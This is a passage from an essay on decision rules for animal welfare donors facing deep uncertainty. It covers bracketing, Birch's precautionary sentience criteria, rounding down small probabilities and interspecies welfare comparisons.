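Kollin and colleagues define two versions. Bottom-up bracketing checks each beneficiary separately, drops everyone for whom neither option ranks above the other, and compares the options on the rest. This can go badly wrong. Suppose a farm has three sheds of hens, and an infection will strike either the second or the third, with no basis for saying which. Programme A does a little for the first shed and treats whichever shed falls ill. Programme B improves conditions in whichever shed stays healthy. (The story is invented, but the numbers come from the paper.)

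| Programme and place of infection | Shed 1 | Shed 2 | Shed 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, infection in shed 2 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, infection in shed 3 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, infection in shed 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, infection in shed 3 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Bottom-up bracketing ignores sheds 2 and 3 because nobody can say which programme is better for either one. It then favours A, which does 1 unit of good for shed 1 while B does none. But wherever the infection strikes, B does 20 units of good in total and A does 11.

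Top-down bracketing avoids this by looking for the largest groups whose combined welfare the donor can compare. A group qualifies if adding anyone else would make the comparison impossible. If the same option is best for every such group, the donor should choose it. If the best option differs between groups, the rule gives no answer. In the shed example, the donor can compare the totals for the whole farm, so B wins. In the repaired donation table, the largest such group is the two children, so nets win. Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing because it keeps any ranking that every probability assignment supports.

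It has an odd implication of its own. Suppose there is a fourth shed that, like the first, gets 1 from programme A. A manager responsible for sheds 1 and 2 would choose A, and so would a manager responsible for sheds 3 and 4, but head office, responsible for all four, would choose B by 20 to 12. The authors accept this, because the doubts about sheds 2 and 3 offset each other only when someone considers the two sheds together.

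An essay by a writer using the name Impartial Partially has since defended bottom-up bracketing. It shared second prize in an essay competition on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The essay argues that reasons to help come from individuals, so if one individual has a complaint against an option and nobody else has a complaint either way, the total gives no ground for overriding that individual's complaint. DiGiovanni, one of the judges, said the essay had moved him towards the bottom-up version.

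Mogensen, another judge, saw a difficulty in how the individuals are described. In the shed example, one could list the beneficiaries as "shed 1", "the infected shed" and "the healthy shed" without changing the hens or the facts. The effect on each beneficiary is then certain. A gives the infected shed 10 and B gives the healthy shed 20, so bottom-up bracketing chooses B.

### A ranking that runs in a circle

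Both versions can rank three options in a circle. In the example below, an event's probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and only the second beneficiary's result depends on the event.

| Grant | First beneficiary | Second beneficiary, if the event happens | Second beneficiary, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Y | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Between X and Y, the second beneficiary could gain or lose, so the donor leaves that beneficiary out, and X wins by 2 to 1. The same happens between Y and Z, where Y wins by 1 to 0. But Z is better than X for the second beneficiary whatever happens, by 8 or by 10, so the donor counts everyone, and Z wins by 6 or 8 overall. The donor therefore ranks X above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X.

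This seems to expose the donor to a sure loss. Suppose the donor holds X and can swap it for X-minus, which is slightly worse for both beneficiaries. If the donor refuses, they can swap X for Y, and if they refuse that too, they can swap X for Z. The donor reasons backwards. At the last step they would take Z. At the step before, they would therefore be choosing between Y and Z, and would take Y. So the first choice is really between X-minus and Y, and the donor takes X-minus, because the first beneficiary gets nearly 2 from it and the effect on the second is set aside. The donor ends up with something worse than X, although they could have kept X by refusing every swap.

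Kollin and colleagues reply that the donor should compare whole plans and rule some out before bracketing. Building on work by the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, they remove every plan that at some point calls for an option worse, on every probability assignment, than another the donor could still reach. This rules out keeping X to the end, because Z is better, and taking X-minus, for the same reason. The plans that end in Y and in Z remain, and bracketing picks Y. Because the first step removes every plan that ends in a sure loss, nobody can exploit the donor in this way.

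A drawback of this reply is that the donor ends up with Y, although bracketing by itself ranks X-minus above Y. The paper argues that a ranking on which every assignment agrees should take precedence, and it prefers the top-down version for the same reason. The same step helps when all three grants are on offer at once. The rankings then form a circle, and for such cases the paper suggests a looser rule, which rejects an option only if some rival beats both that option and everything that option beats. All three grants pass, even X, which is worse than Z on every assignment. If the donor strikes out X first, Y wins.

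### Arthropods under the crops

Farm reforms have side effects on wild animals that seem well suited to bracketing. Grilo's estimate of 650,000 years of arthropod life for each year of broiler life starts from feed. Slower-growing broilers eat more, so a kilogram of meat takes about 0.92 kilograms of extra feed, even after allowing for a small fall in sales due to higher prices. Growing that feed takes about two more square metres of cropland for a year. Grilo assumes 671 million arthropods per hectare, the average for all land, and guesses that extra cropland reduces that density by 30%.

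On Grilo's own estimate of how much a broiler reform helps each broiler, the reform's effect on arthropods is more than forty times as large as the gain to the broiler. For cage-free reforms, the effect is about 3.4 times as large as the gain, because hens in barns eat only slightly more than hens in cages. Uncertainty about how much an arthropod can feel is enough to widen the range to between 0 and about 1,700 times for broiler reforms, and between 0 and 124 times for cage-free reforms. Grilo's estimate would have to be more than 460 times too high for the effect of a broiler reform on arthropods to be less than a tenth of the gain. Because the effect on arthropods could be good or bad, he concludes that it is unclear whether chicken reforms help or harm overall.

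Top-down bracketing implies that the donor should fund the reform. The donor can't say whether any group made up only of arthropods gains or loses. For a group of chickens and arthropods, the donor can say so only if the group has so few arthropods that the chickens' gain outweighs any possible harm to the arthropods. Every group the donor can judge therefore gains overall.

This answer depends on the donor having no opinion about arthropod lives. Take a campaign to reduce meat eating, which shrinks cropland and probably raises the number of wild animals. If the donor thinks that most wild animals suffer more than they enjoy, but can't say by how much, then the effects on some groups of farmed animals favor the campaign and the effects on some groups of wild animals count against it. Clifton uses a similar case to show that the largest comparable groups can conflict, and bracketing then gives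 no more guidance than maximality. So a donor who learns something about wild animals may lose an answer they had before. This isn't irrational, since the new reason is a real one, but it makes the verdicts fragile. *How One Clueless Layman Makes Decisions in Animal Welfare*, which describes a working method close to bracketing, concedes that the verdict on a project easily flips once a well-evidenced side effect is discovered.

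### Why doubt about the weights stays in

Bracketing does not settle the chicken–insect case. The chicken campaign is certainly better for the chickens, and the insect campaign for the insects. Because it is clear which campaign is better for each animal, bottom-up bracketing drops nobody and has to compare the totals, which depend on whether a chicken's welfare range is 4 or 40 times an insect's. Top-down bracketing gives conflicting groups. At either ratio, the chicken campaign is better for all the chickens together with up to 47% of the insects, while the insect campaign is better for all the insects together with up to 21% of the chickens.

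Bracketing is a method for side effects, and it can't settle a choice between two species when the doubt concerns how much each one feels. If a donor leaves out the ratio between the species because nobody knows it, two gains remain with no way to compare them. Choosing a convenient ratio in order to carry on would still be a best guess. Kollin and colleagues assume that the value of each outcome to each beneficiary is known and comparable. They note that deep uncertainty also challenges this assumption, but leave the matter for other work.

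### DiGiovanni's tests for animal projects

DiGiovanni (2025), in *What to do about near-term cluelessness in animal welfare*, applies the idea to charity evaluation without tying it to the formal definitions. He asks when a project is better than doing nothing, and sets three conditions:

- The benefits that deserve weight in the decision outweigh every way of backfiring that deserves at least as much weight.
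- The verdict is the same under every reasonable choice of inputs.
- The verdict allows for considerations that nobody has thought of yet.

He illustrates the first with a charity that promotes electrical stunning of fish before slaughter. Humane slaughter might make society complacent and lead, centuries later, to the mistreatment of vast numbers of digital minds. It might just as well widen people's sympathies and prevent that. DiGiovanni would leave out both possibilities. But if workers botch the stunning often enough, it causes more pain to the fish it is supposed to help, and evidence about that is as relevant as evidence about the benefit. He warns that it is tempting to drop every indirect effect and keep only the intended one.

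For the second condition, DiGiovanni imagines a campaign for a new chicken reform that raises prices, so some customers eat fish and shrimp instead. The donor thinks the reform might remove 30% of each chicken's suffering, or only 5%. For each year of chicken suffering the reform affects, fish and shrimp farming might add 0.5% or 25% of a year of suffering. DiGiovanni works out the best and worst combinations, and the other two can be calculated the same way.

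| Share of chicken suffering removed | Fish and shrimp suffering rises by 0.5% | Fish and shrimp suffering rises by 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Total falls by 29.5% | Total falls by 5% |
| 5% | Total falls by 4.5% | Total rises by 20% |

The campaign fails because one defensible pair of inputs makes it harmful. This standard is demanding, because three of the four combinations favour the campaign, and a donor who used the midpoints, 17.5% and 12.75%, would expect suffering to fall by 4.75% and would go ahead.

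The table also counts a year of suffering equally whichever species experiences it. If all the substitutes are shrimp, Rethink Priorities' median welfare ranges reduce the 25% to 2.3%, and the campaign does good in all four cells. Duffy's mean welfare ranges reduce it only to 14%, and the campaign is again harmful in the bottom right cell. So the verdict on a chicken reform can depend on the welfare range assigned to shrimp.

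DiGiovanni adds that a verdict shouldn't rest on the difference between two tiny probabilities, such as 0.001 and 0.0001, because nobody can reliably tell them apart by intuition. It also shouldn't depend on which past cases the donor treats as comparable. In another invented example, advocates consider a confrontational tactic on behalf of insects. Across all earlier animal campaigns, the tactic worked 15% of the time and backfired 5% of the time. In the few campaigns for smaller animals, it worked 5% of the time and backfired 10% of the time. The first record favors the tactic and the second counts against it, but the second is more relevant and based on far fewer cases.

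### Considerations nobody has thought of

The third condition is motivated by past surprises. Researchers have found that eating less beef may increase the number of wild animals, or lead people to eat more meat from smaller animals, and either effect could turn a benefit into a harm. DiGiovanni thinks that once someone discovers a new consideration, we can no longer assume that the undiscovered ones cancel out the way the remote effects of helping an old lady across the road do, because the discovery is evidence about what else is missing. Kollin and colleagues reach a similar view by adding a catch-all possibility for everything the donor has failed to imagine. They see no principled way to decide how probable it is, and take this as a reason for very wide credal sets.

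A condition about the unknown could rule out every project if applied strictly. DiGiovanni uses it mainly to compare projects, assuming that long, unfamiliar causal chains have more unexpected effects than short ones. He prefers projects that work quickly through a well-understood mechanism, with measurable results and a way to stop. This counts against general outreach meant to widen people's moral concern, because its benefits arrive late and through complex social processes. It also weakens the argument that a more animal-friendly society will eventually make up for the harm that reforms do to wild animals now.

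DiGiovanni compares a welfare reform with a campaign to stop the construction of new factory farms. The reform costs less per animal, but past reforms have had disappointing side effects, such as injuries among cage-free hens, while an animal that never enters a factory farm certainly doesn't suffer there. If the reform is worth between −1 and 1, the blocking campaign 0.5 and doing nothing 0, then blocking beats doing nothing, and the reform is unranked against both. Maximality then permits either campaign. DiGiovanni leans towards blocking because it is clearly better than at least one other option, though he offers this as an intuition.

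More humane slaughter for farmed invertebrates tentatively comes out as the best project. Invertebrate farms use little land, so changes there matter less for wild animals. Killing insects faster, for instance by grinding them, is also less likely than changing their living conditions to affect them in complicated ways or to make farming more efficient. If the reform raises prices, customers would tend to switch to larger animals, so fewer animals would die for the same amount of food. Grilo, who works with precise expected values, also favours work on invertebrates, partly because changing the slaughter method hardly affects how much feed farmers need. But DiGiovanni cautions that if the relative weights of invertebrates and vertebrates are too ambiguous, even the switch to larger animals could leave the donor unable to judge the reform.

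### What counts as one beneficiary

In the donation table each beneficiary is a child or a generation, but the rule needs a general definition of a beneficiary. Kollin and colleagues consider whole persons, short episodes in a person's life, and regions of space and time. The choice matters a lot for farm reforms. A conventional broiler lives for about six weeks, so the birds that benefit from a reform haven't hatched when the donor gives, and the reform may change which birds hatch.

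In the earlier cage-free example, a caged hen has a welfare of −2.5 for the year and a barn hen −1.25. If different hens exist in the two cases, and a hen that never exists has a welfare of zero, the reform spares each caged hen 2.5 and leaves each barn hen 1.25 worse off, so the donor can still see that it is better on balance. But the same assumption means counting enormous numbers of possible future people, some of whom would have happy lives only if the donor buys nets, and others only if the donor grants wishes. Clifton points out that these two populations form conflicting groups, so bracketing gives no verdict on the choice between nets and wishes, which it was meant to settle. If an animal that never exists instead has no welfare level, the donor can't compare the options for any single hen, and bracketing excludes the hens along with the future people.

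Regions of space and time avoid both problems. The region that contains the barn next year is better off with the reform, whichever hens are in it, and the donor can leave out regions in the distant future. The regions must be small, because the donor might have to leave out the whole of any region that contained both the hens and the mites in nearby fields. A harder objection is that nobody cares about regions for their own sake. Clifton sees an unhappy choice between units that matter morally and units that give much guidance.

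One possible compromise is to use moments in a person's life as the units, instead of whole lives. Toby Crisford, who won a prize for his comments in the same competition, imagines an act that gives him a snack today and leaves buried glass that will very probably injure someone in a hundred years. The act also has a large effect on the distant future, which might be good or bad for the injured person too. If the units are whole lives, the injured person is set aside and the act looks right because of the snack. If they are moments, the moment of injury still counts and the act looks wrong. DiGiovanni finds moments more plausible than persons, but Aldred and Tremlett quote his doubt that any well-motivated version of the approach will guide action, since a gift to the malaria charity is still good for some far-future individuals and bad for others.

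### Ignorance about neglected animals

In an essay for the EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), Ben St argues that bracketing treats a gap in the evidence as a fact about the world, when the gap may exist because nobody paid for the research. Funders and universities tend to study economically valuable species and changes that existing farms can afford, so the animals whose welfare is hardest to assess are often those that institutions chose not to study. For decapods such as crabs and lobsters, researchers have looked at live boiling and stunning, but far less at storage, transport or what a good life for a crab would be. He proposes an audit before any bracketing, to separate questions that remain unresolved after careful investigation from those that nobody has investigated. Donors would leave out only the first kind, and would revisit the decision as evidence comes in.

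Setting aside effects that cannot be weighed is more likely to exclude animals that a project affects by accident than animals it is meant to help. When a project is aimed at crabs, doubt about whether they feel anything doesn't remove them from the comparison. Better stunning helps them if they are sentient and does them no harm if they are not, so it ranks above doing nothing. Soil arthropods, however, drop out of the chicken decision because so little is known about their lives, though a few good studies might bring them back in.

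The audit would be hard to carry out, though, because ignorance about soil mites has both causes. Few people have studied their welfare, and the question would be very difficult even with generous funding. Bracketing also does not yet have a good way to determine when research is worth funding. Kollin and colleagues admit that their sequential rule may fail to recommend gathering information that would let a donor include more beneficiaries in the comparison, even when doing so seems plainly required.

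### Bracketing between moral views

DiGiovanni also applies the idea to moral uncertainty. He imagines a person deciding whether to kick a puppy. An onlooker might be so outraged that they work harder at preventing human extinction, or the kick might have the opposite effect. The possible consequences are so large that an impartial sum of welfare can't show the kick is wrong. Suppose the person gives 90% of their weight to this impartial view and 10% to views that forbid the kick, such as following one's conscience. Averaging the views doesn't help, because the huge, uncertain numbers from the impartial view dominate the average. DiGiovanni would leave out the impartial view because it gives no verdict, and act on the views that do.

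He thinks the choice of units is less arbitrary here, since a person who is unsure about morality already compares moral views one by one. But views can be divided too. Kuutti Lappalainen gives the example of Elena, an engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in a product and can either leak it to the press or report it internally. If she divides her weight between a mildly partial consequentialism and virtue ethics, both options are permissible. If she splits each view into two purer ones and gives each pair the weight of the original view, only one option is permissible. In another essay in the EA Forum collection, Ameenah proposes counting a verdict only if it holds under every legitimate way of dividing the views. This still rules out kicking the puppy, but Ameenah accepts that it would settle fewer cases.

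Unlike the original version, this one can break the deadlock between chickens and insects. Suppose a donor gives 99% of their weight to adding up welfare, without settling how to weigh chickens against insects, and 1% to a view that puts birds before insects. The first view can't rank the two options, so the donor sets it aside and funds the chickens. If the 1% had gone to a view that favours the most neglected animals, the donor would have funded the insects.

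## Thresholds and precaution in place of multiplication

If there is good enough evidence that crabs feel pain, a government can require cooks to stun them before boiling them, as long as stunning works and doesn't cost too much. It doesn't need to know what a crab's pain is worth in human terms, or to multiply the probability that crabs feel pain by the number of crabs. Shriver, in *The Role of Neuroscience in Precise, Precautionary, and Probabilistic Accounts of Sentience*, recommends this kind of precaution for basic protections.

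### Five criteria out of eight

The philosopher Jonathan Birch has done most to turn this idea into a method. His *Animal sentience and the precautionary principle* (2017) proposed a framework for deciding when inconclusive evidence justifies protecting animals by law. In a 2021 review of the evidence on octopuses, crabs and their relatives, he and four colleagues set out eight criteria. Researchers grade their confidence that a group of animals meets each one, and high or very high confidence in any five counts as strong enough evidence to include the animals in welfare law. Gibbons and colleagues applied the criteria to insects in 2022, and their results for two orders are below.

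| Criterion | What researchers look for | Adult flies and mosquitoes | Adult cockroaches and termites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nociceptors | Nerve cells that respond specifically to harmful stimuli | Met | Met |
| Integrative brain regions | Regions that combine information from several senses | Met | Met |
| Integrated nociception | Pathways from the nociceptors to those regions | Met | Met |
| Analgesia | Painkillers, or the animal's own chemicals, change its response to harm | Met | Met |
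| Motivational trade-offs | The animal weighs harm against reward | Met | Not shown |
| Flexible self-protection | It guards or tends the injured spot | Not shown | Met |
| Associative learning | It learns to avoid cues that go with harm | Met | Met |
| Analgesia preference | It seeks out painkillers when injured | Not shown | Not shown |

Both groups score six, but this does not mean that flies probably feel pain. An unconscious human patient meets the first four criteria, and rats whose higher brain has been disconnected still protect their injuries. Supporters of the framework accept that it will sometimes protect animals that feel nothing, because they think failing to protect animals that feel pain is worse. In *Scientific uncertainty and the animal sentience precautionary principle*, Woodruff objected that Birch's 2017 version set the bar so low that policymakers might ignore the principle.

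*Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* (Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, 2025) answers this kind of worry with a historical example. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act from a handful of species to all warm-blooded animals, including birds. Fischer and colleagues reviewed the research available in 1969, most of it on pigeons, and judged that birds would have met three of the eight criteria. Anyone who thinks the legislators were right to protect birds on that evidence should accept that five criteria are enough for insects. One could object that the legislators already assumed birds have feelings. Fischer and colleagues reply that this assumption was much less obvious then, because many people thought consciousness required a neocortex, which birds lack.

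A bigger weakness of the precedent is that the 1970 law left out birds used in research and agriculture, so chicken farmers did not have to change anything. Evidence that justifies a cheap protection may not justify an expensive one. Fischer and colleagues agree that the bar should rise with the cost, but doubt that moral consideration for insects would be very burdensome. The argument also works just as well for a threshold of three, because it shows that five is high enough but not that four is too low.

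### How the score depends on the method

The checklist weights all eight criteria equally, although some are probably better evidence than others. Fischer and colleagues suggest that analgesia preference might be worth two points and associative learning one, with weak evidence earning a quarter of the points. If analgesia preference is worth two points, every other criterion is worth one, and the pass mark stays at five eighths of the total, flies need 5.6 points out of 9 and still pass with six. If analgesia preference is worth three points, they need 6.25 out of 10 and fail with the same six. Fischer and colleagues expect such changes to affect which precautions insects deserve, but not whether they deserve any.

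The score also depends on how researchers group the animals. Flies and cockroaches each score six, but insects as a class score seven, because the evidence of trade-offs comes from flies and the evidence of self-protection comes from cockroaches. In an extreme case, two orders that would each fail alone could have a perfect score together, if one met only the first four criteria and the other only the last four.

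Grouping species by order has problems too. Most of the evidence on the order of bees, wasps and ants comes from fairly large social species, but most species in that order are tiny, solitary parasitic wasps. Fleas, among the closest relatives of flies, would get a very low rating for nociceptors because nobody has studied them, even though every insect studied so far has genes for the ion channels that detect harm. Fischer and colleagues would count evidence from related groups, depending on how easily the trait is gained or lost in evolution.

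A missing point can mean that nobody has looked for a trait or that researchers looked and didn't find it, and Fischer and colleagues want the framework to distinguish these cases. Carranza Pinedo (2026), in *How precaution should track uncertainty in animal sentience judgements*, argues more generally that precaution should depend on how uncertain the judgement is. An untested flea and a thoroughly tested worm might both score two, but a single experiment could easily change the flea's score. Cheap, temporary protection combined with research seems right for the flea but less so for the worm.

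### What counts as proportionate

Without a limit, precaution could require extensive changes to everyday life. In *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, Knutsson and Munthe (2017) mention the writer Brian Tomasik, who recommends replacing lawns with gravel, driving less on wet roads and walking less on grass to spare small invertebrates. In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) limits precaution by requiring it to be proportionate.

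Birch first asks experts which animals are "sentience candidates". An animal is a candidate if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and if there is enough evidence to identify the risks to its welfare and design precautions. His list includes all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and adult insects. Insect larvae and the suborder that contains most farmed shrimp are only "investigation priorities", meaning that more research could plausibly make them candidates. Many farmed invertebrates therefore fall just short of being candidates, though Birch would still require companies that farm them to get a licence and sign up to a code of good practice.

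Anyone whose decisions could make a candidate suffer is negligent, in Birch's view, if they don't consider what precautions would be proportionate. He proposes that a panel of about 150 randomly chosen citizens should put each possible measure through four tests:

1. Is it permissible in principle, given shared values and basic human rights?
2. Is it adequate? It should reduce the risk to an acceptable level or, if nothing can do that, by as much as any permissible measure can.
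3. Is it reasonably necessary, with no costs beyond those needed to make it adequate?
4. Is it consistent with how people treat similar risks, and does it avoid creating a new risk that is just as serious?

For crabs, doing nothing would probably fail the second test. A ban on eating crabs would fail the third if stunning already reduced the risk enough. Birch thinks it proportionate to ban boiling animals alive without stunning. He also thinks it proportionate to ban octopus farming, because he doubts that anyone could farm octopuses humanely. He offers both bans as proposals for a panel to debate.

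Scientists tell the panel how far each measure would reduce the risk, and the citizens on it decide how much risk is acceptable. Birch leaves this to citizens because it is a question of values, and he doesn't believe that ethicists have special authority over how a society should resolve its moral conflicts. The panel may look at a cost-benefit analysis, but should not let the value judgements in it settle the matter. Birch also rejects any fixed target, such as cutting the probability of harm to 10%, because the number would be arbitrary and people disagree about the probabilities.

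Under Sebo's multiplication rule, the case for helping crabs is twice as strong when there are twice as many of them. Birch's panel computes no total, so it can conclude that cooks should stun crabs without deciding whether a thousand crabs matter more than one person.

The panel still needs probabilities even if it avoids the sum. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) objects that people who cannot estimate the chance of machine consciousness have no way to tell which precautions fit the risk. This problem arises for animals too. Birch wants experts to describe risks with standard phrases tied to ranges of probability. His example is a British government scale on which "realistic possibility" starts at 40%, which he considers too high. The panel therefore uses rough probabilities, but weighs them against costs without a formula.

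Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, think that the framework's practical consequences depend entirely on proportionality, which Birch leaves to a committee. They also point out that caution can support either restricting or allowing fishing until the evidence is clear, depending on whether one most fears hurting fish or harming the people who live by fishing. Żuradzki likewise asks Birch to justify his priority in a way that accounts for the differences between domains.

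A panel of humans is also likely to favour humans. No ordinary panel would consider destroying London to save the insects that die there. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong imagine giving each species seats in proportion to its numbers, its probability of sentience and its degree of sentience. If there are 10¹⁹ insects, each with a 10% chance of having a millionth of human sentience, they would get about a hundred seats for every human seat.

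Birch can say that people who disagree could accept his procedure, which is a sensible aim for a law. The procedure is less useful to a panel member, who still has to decide how to vote. Proportionality is also hard to write into a statute. Klein (2017), in *Precaution, proportionality and proper commitments*, expects the resulting laws to be coarser than we would like.

### Rounding down

Others still multiply probabilities by stakes, but apply a threshold so that very small probabilities of very large stakes don't decide everything. Suppose a donor thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that bacteria feel anything, and that if they do, each feels a trillionth as much as a person. There are roughly 10³⁰ bacteria on Earth, so without a threshold the donor would have to give them as much weight as 10³⁰ × 10⁻¹² × 10⁻¹² = 1,000,000 people, despite being almost certain that they feel nothing.

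Someone who rounds down treats any outcome below some probability threshold as impossible, then maximises expected value over the rest. The philosopher Bradley Monton worked out his own threshold from a coin game that pays $2 if the first heads comes on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each possible toss adds $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite. Monton would pay $50 to play, so he must be ignoring everything after the fiftieth toss, which puts his threshold at about one in two quadrillion.

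In Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, Clatterbuck distinguishes two kinds of small probability. The first is a known chance, like that of a fair coin landing tails fifty times in a row. The second is a low credence that reflects ignorance about what the world is like, such as the credence that a mugger will keep his promise to repay your wallet with a billion dollars. No record of how often muggers keep such promises supports that credence. She defends rounding down mainly for the second kind.

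Ignoring small known chances can lead to bad decisions. Clatterbuck takes an example from the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell in which an asteroid is about to destroy the Earth and a billion people could each launch a missile with a one-in-a-billion chance of stopping it. If the chances are independent, a billion launches would succeed about 63% of the time. But if everyone ignores chances below one in 100 million, nobody launches. The same threshold could lead a driver not to wear a seat belt. If the chance of an accident on a three-mile trip is one in 100,000, the chance of an accident in any particular inch is about one in 19 billion, so the driver could ignore the risk in every inch.

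Chances of sentience do not add up across donors in this way, because all gifts to bacteria fail together if bacteria feel nothing. They may add up across species, as in the example of Shane's five gifts. Suppose a donor ignores any probability below one in a thousand, and thinks each of a thousand microscopic species has a one in 10,000 chance of being sentient. The donor would ignore each species considered alone. But if their sentience is independent, there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them is sentient, so the donor would not ignore the group.

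Clatterbuck's reason for ignoring low credences is that evidence has limited resolution. A ruler marked in centimetres can show that a board is between 10 and 11 centimetres wide, but can't distinguish 10.4 from 10.6. In the same way, no evidence about bacteria distinguishes a credence of one in a billion from one in a trillion, although the expected values differ a thousandfold. This makes the threshold less arbitrary, because it depends on how good the evidence is, but someone still has to decide how imprecise the evidence must be before a credence is ignored.

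It also isn't obvious why a blurred credence should be rounded to zero rather than to a small positive number. Clatterbuck answers that it depends on the consequences of error. If there is one remote danger, and ignoring it would be much worse than guarding against it needlessly, she would use a higher figure from the range. If there are many remote possibilities that favor different actions, she would ignore them all. She also raises a problem for the view that one may act on any credence in the range. Some model of the world almost always gives an outcome no chance. For instance, an old theory holds that consciousness requires a neocortex, which would mean shrimp feel nothing. A donor who gives that theory any credence might claim permission to round the probability that shrimp are conscious down to zero.

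*Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) shows that some choices have the same troubling structure without involving any small probabilities. Suppose a law that would do a million units of good is about as likely to pass as to fail, and a donation would raise its chance of passing from 0.499999 to 0.500001. The same money could do one unit of good for certain. The donation adds two units in expectation, so expected value favours it. Rounding small probabilities down to zero doesn't change this, because passing and failing each have a probability of about a half. Tarsney proves that a general rule of preferring the sure gain conflicts with some very plausible principles, including that preferences should not be circular. He suggests that people who dislike such gambles should have incomplete preferences about them. His argument matters more for political campaigns than for doubts about bacteria,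 because no donation changes the chance that bacteria are sentient.

### A "nontrivial" probability

Arguments for helping very small animals often begin with the claim that even a 1% chance that they suffer is enough. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, criticizes the same kind of argument when it is made about longtermism, the view that we should prioritize improving the very distant future. Chappell had written that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Thorstad objects that defenders of strong claims use such percentages in place of evidence.

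Thorstad's first point is that anyone can invent a possibility with enormous stakes. If someone proposes that a dictator called Carol will one day torture every living being, the reasonable response is to call this implausible, without inventing a kind dictator to balance her. Second, competing claims about the future can't all be true, so most must have very low probabilities, and Thorstad would readily put some below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Third, an argument becomes much less likely to be right as it relies on more such claims. If it needs four independent claims, each with a probability of 1%, it has one chance in 100 million of being right.

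Chappell replied that people reasonably disagree about what is implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default. Chappell also thinks that refusing to give a number amounts in practice to giving zero, even though we can often tell that a positive estimate is better.

For insects, Thorstad's second point has little force. "Flies can suffer" has only one alternative, "flies cannot suffer", so its probability need not be tiny, and Gibbons and colleagues had more than 250 papers on insects to draw on. A 1% credence that flies are sentient is therefore not invented in the way that a credence in bacterial sentience might be. The third point is more serious. A campaign to reduce the number of soil mites does good only if mites are sentient, they feel more than a negligible amount, their lives are bad on average, and the campaign reduces their numbers.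 Multiplying four chances of 50% gives about 6%, which is high enough to matter, but multiplying four chances of 1% gives one in 100 million, which is not.

Thorstad mentions thresholds for rounding small probabilities down to zero that range from about one in 100,000 to Monton's one in two quadrillion. Even the highest would keep shrimp and flies in the calculation, because the lowest credence in their sentience that Rethink Priorities considers reasonable is one in a hundred.

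### Two species over the line

A farmer who keeps chickens and crickets can take precautions for both, but a donor who can pay for only one campaign needs a ranking. Birch's first principle is also a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, and a donor who helps chickens does not cause insects to suffer. Birch's framework therefore gives more guidance to governments and farmers than to charities.

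The scores can't supply the ranking, because they measure how much evidence there is that an animal feels pain, not how intense the pain is. Lane and Clayton (2026), in *Dimensional welfare beyond pain*, make a related distinction, using the criteria to establish that an animal's welfare is at stake and a separate framework covering five aspects of conscious experience to describe what is at stake. A donor could learn more about chickens and insects from profiles of that kind, but would still have to weigh one profile against the other.

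Rounding down does not help with the chicken–insect case either. The decision there changes when the credence in the higher ratio is one eighth, far above any proposed threshold, so both hypotheses stay in the calculation.

Birch's categories do separate the two campaigns if the insects are larvae, as farmed black soldier flies are. Adult chickens are sentience candidates, while larvae are only investigation priorities. But as Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, some investigation priorities may be just as sentient as the candidates and less studied, so a donor who funded the chicken campaign for this reason would partly be ranking animals by how much research people have done on them.

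## What the evidence about animals can settle

A donor who knew the welfare ranges of a chicken and an insect could choose between the two campaigns by checking whether the ratio was above 8.5, without needing a credal set, a worst-case rule or bracketing. Scientists cannot measure a welfare range directly, but they can record how animals behave, how their bodies respond and what their brains are like. If that evidence established the ratio even roughly, say between 20 and 60, the dispute about decision rules would not affect the choice.

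### Two otters

The most direct approach is to measure how strongly each animal reacts. Browning, in *The problem of interspecies welfare comparisons*, uses two otters, Paddy and Sneezy, to show what goes wrong with this. Suppose each gets some yabbies, a kind of crayfish, and a scientist combines each otter's calls and changes in heart rate into one score. Paddy scores 200 and Sneezy 100. Across all the conditions the scientist tries, from worst to best, Paddy's scores run from 15 to 350 and Sneezy's from 2 to 180.

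If a given score stands for the same feeling in both otters, Paddy, who scores 200, enjoys the yabbies twice as much as Sneezy, who scores 100. But perhaps both otters feel equally strongly at their best and at their worst, and Sneezy just shows it less. Each score should then be read against that otter's own range, which runs from 15 to 350 for Paddy and from 2 to 180 for Sneezy. Both scores are about 55% of the way up the range, so the otters enjoy the treat about equally. The measurements fit both interpretations, and so would more measurements of the same kind.

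Browning thinks scientists can often choose between the readings when the animals are closely related. Two otters have similar brains and a shared evolutionary history, so their feelings are probably similar. And if Paddy scores higher than Sneezy on several indicators produced by separate bodily mechanisms, a stronger feeling explains this better than several unrelated exaggerations.

This support fails when the species differ. A mouse that urinates in a new place is marking it with scent, while a rat that does so is afraid. Tethering reduces a hormonal stress response in bulls and increases it in pigs. Browning doubts that scientists could compare a lion with a lungfish in this way, though both are vertebrates, and a chicken and a fly have even less in common.

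### From traits to a number

Rethink Priorities instead asked what kind of mind each species has. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* (2023), which sets out a method of this kind, explains that researchers cannot measure an animal's feelings directly, so they rely on proxies and need some way to validate them.

Rethink Priorities chose its stand-ins for intensity of feeling based on theories of what feelings are for. Some scientists think feelings let an animal know how much something matters. Others think they let it compare food, danger and rest on a single scale when making choices, or that they help it learn. On all these views, an animal that represents more of the world, makes more complicated decisions or has a richer emotional life might also feel more intensely. The team listed more than 100 traits that could indicate more intense feeling, including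 parental care, a concept of oneself, and reversal learning, which means dropping a habit that no longer brings a reward. Reviewers then searched the literature on 11 farmed species and judged whether each species had each trait.
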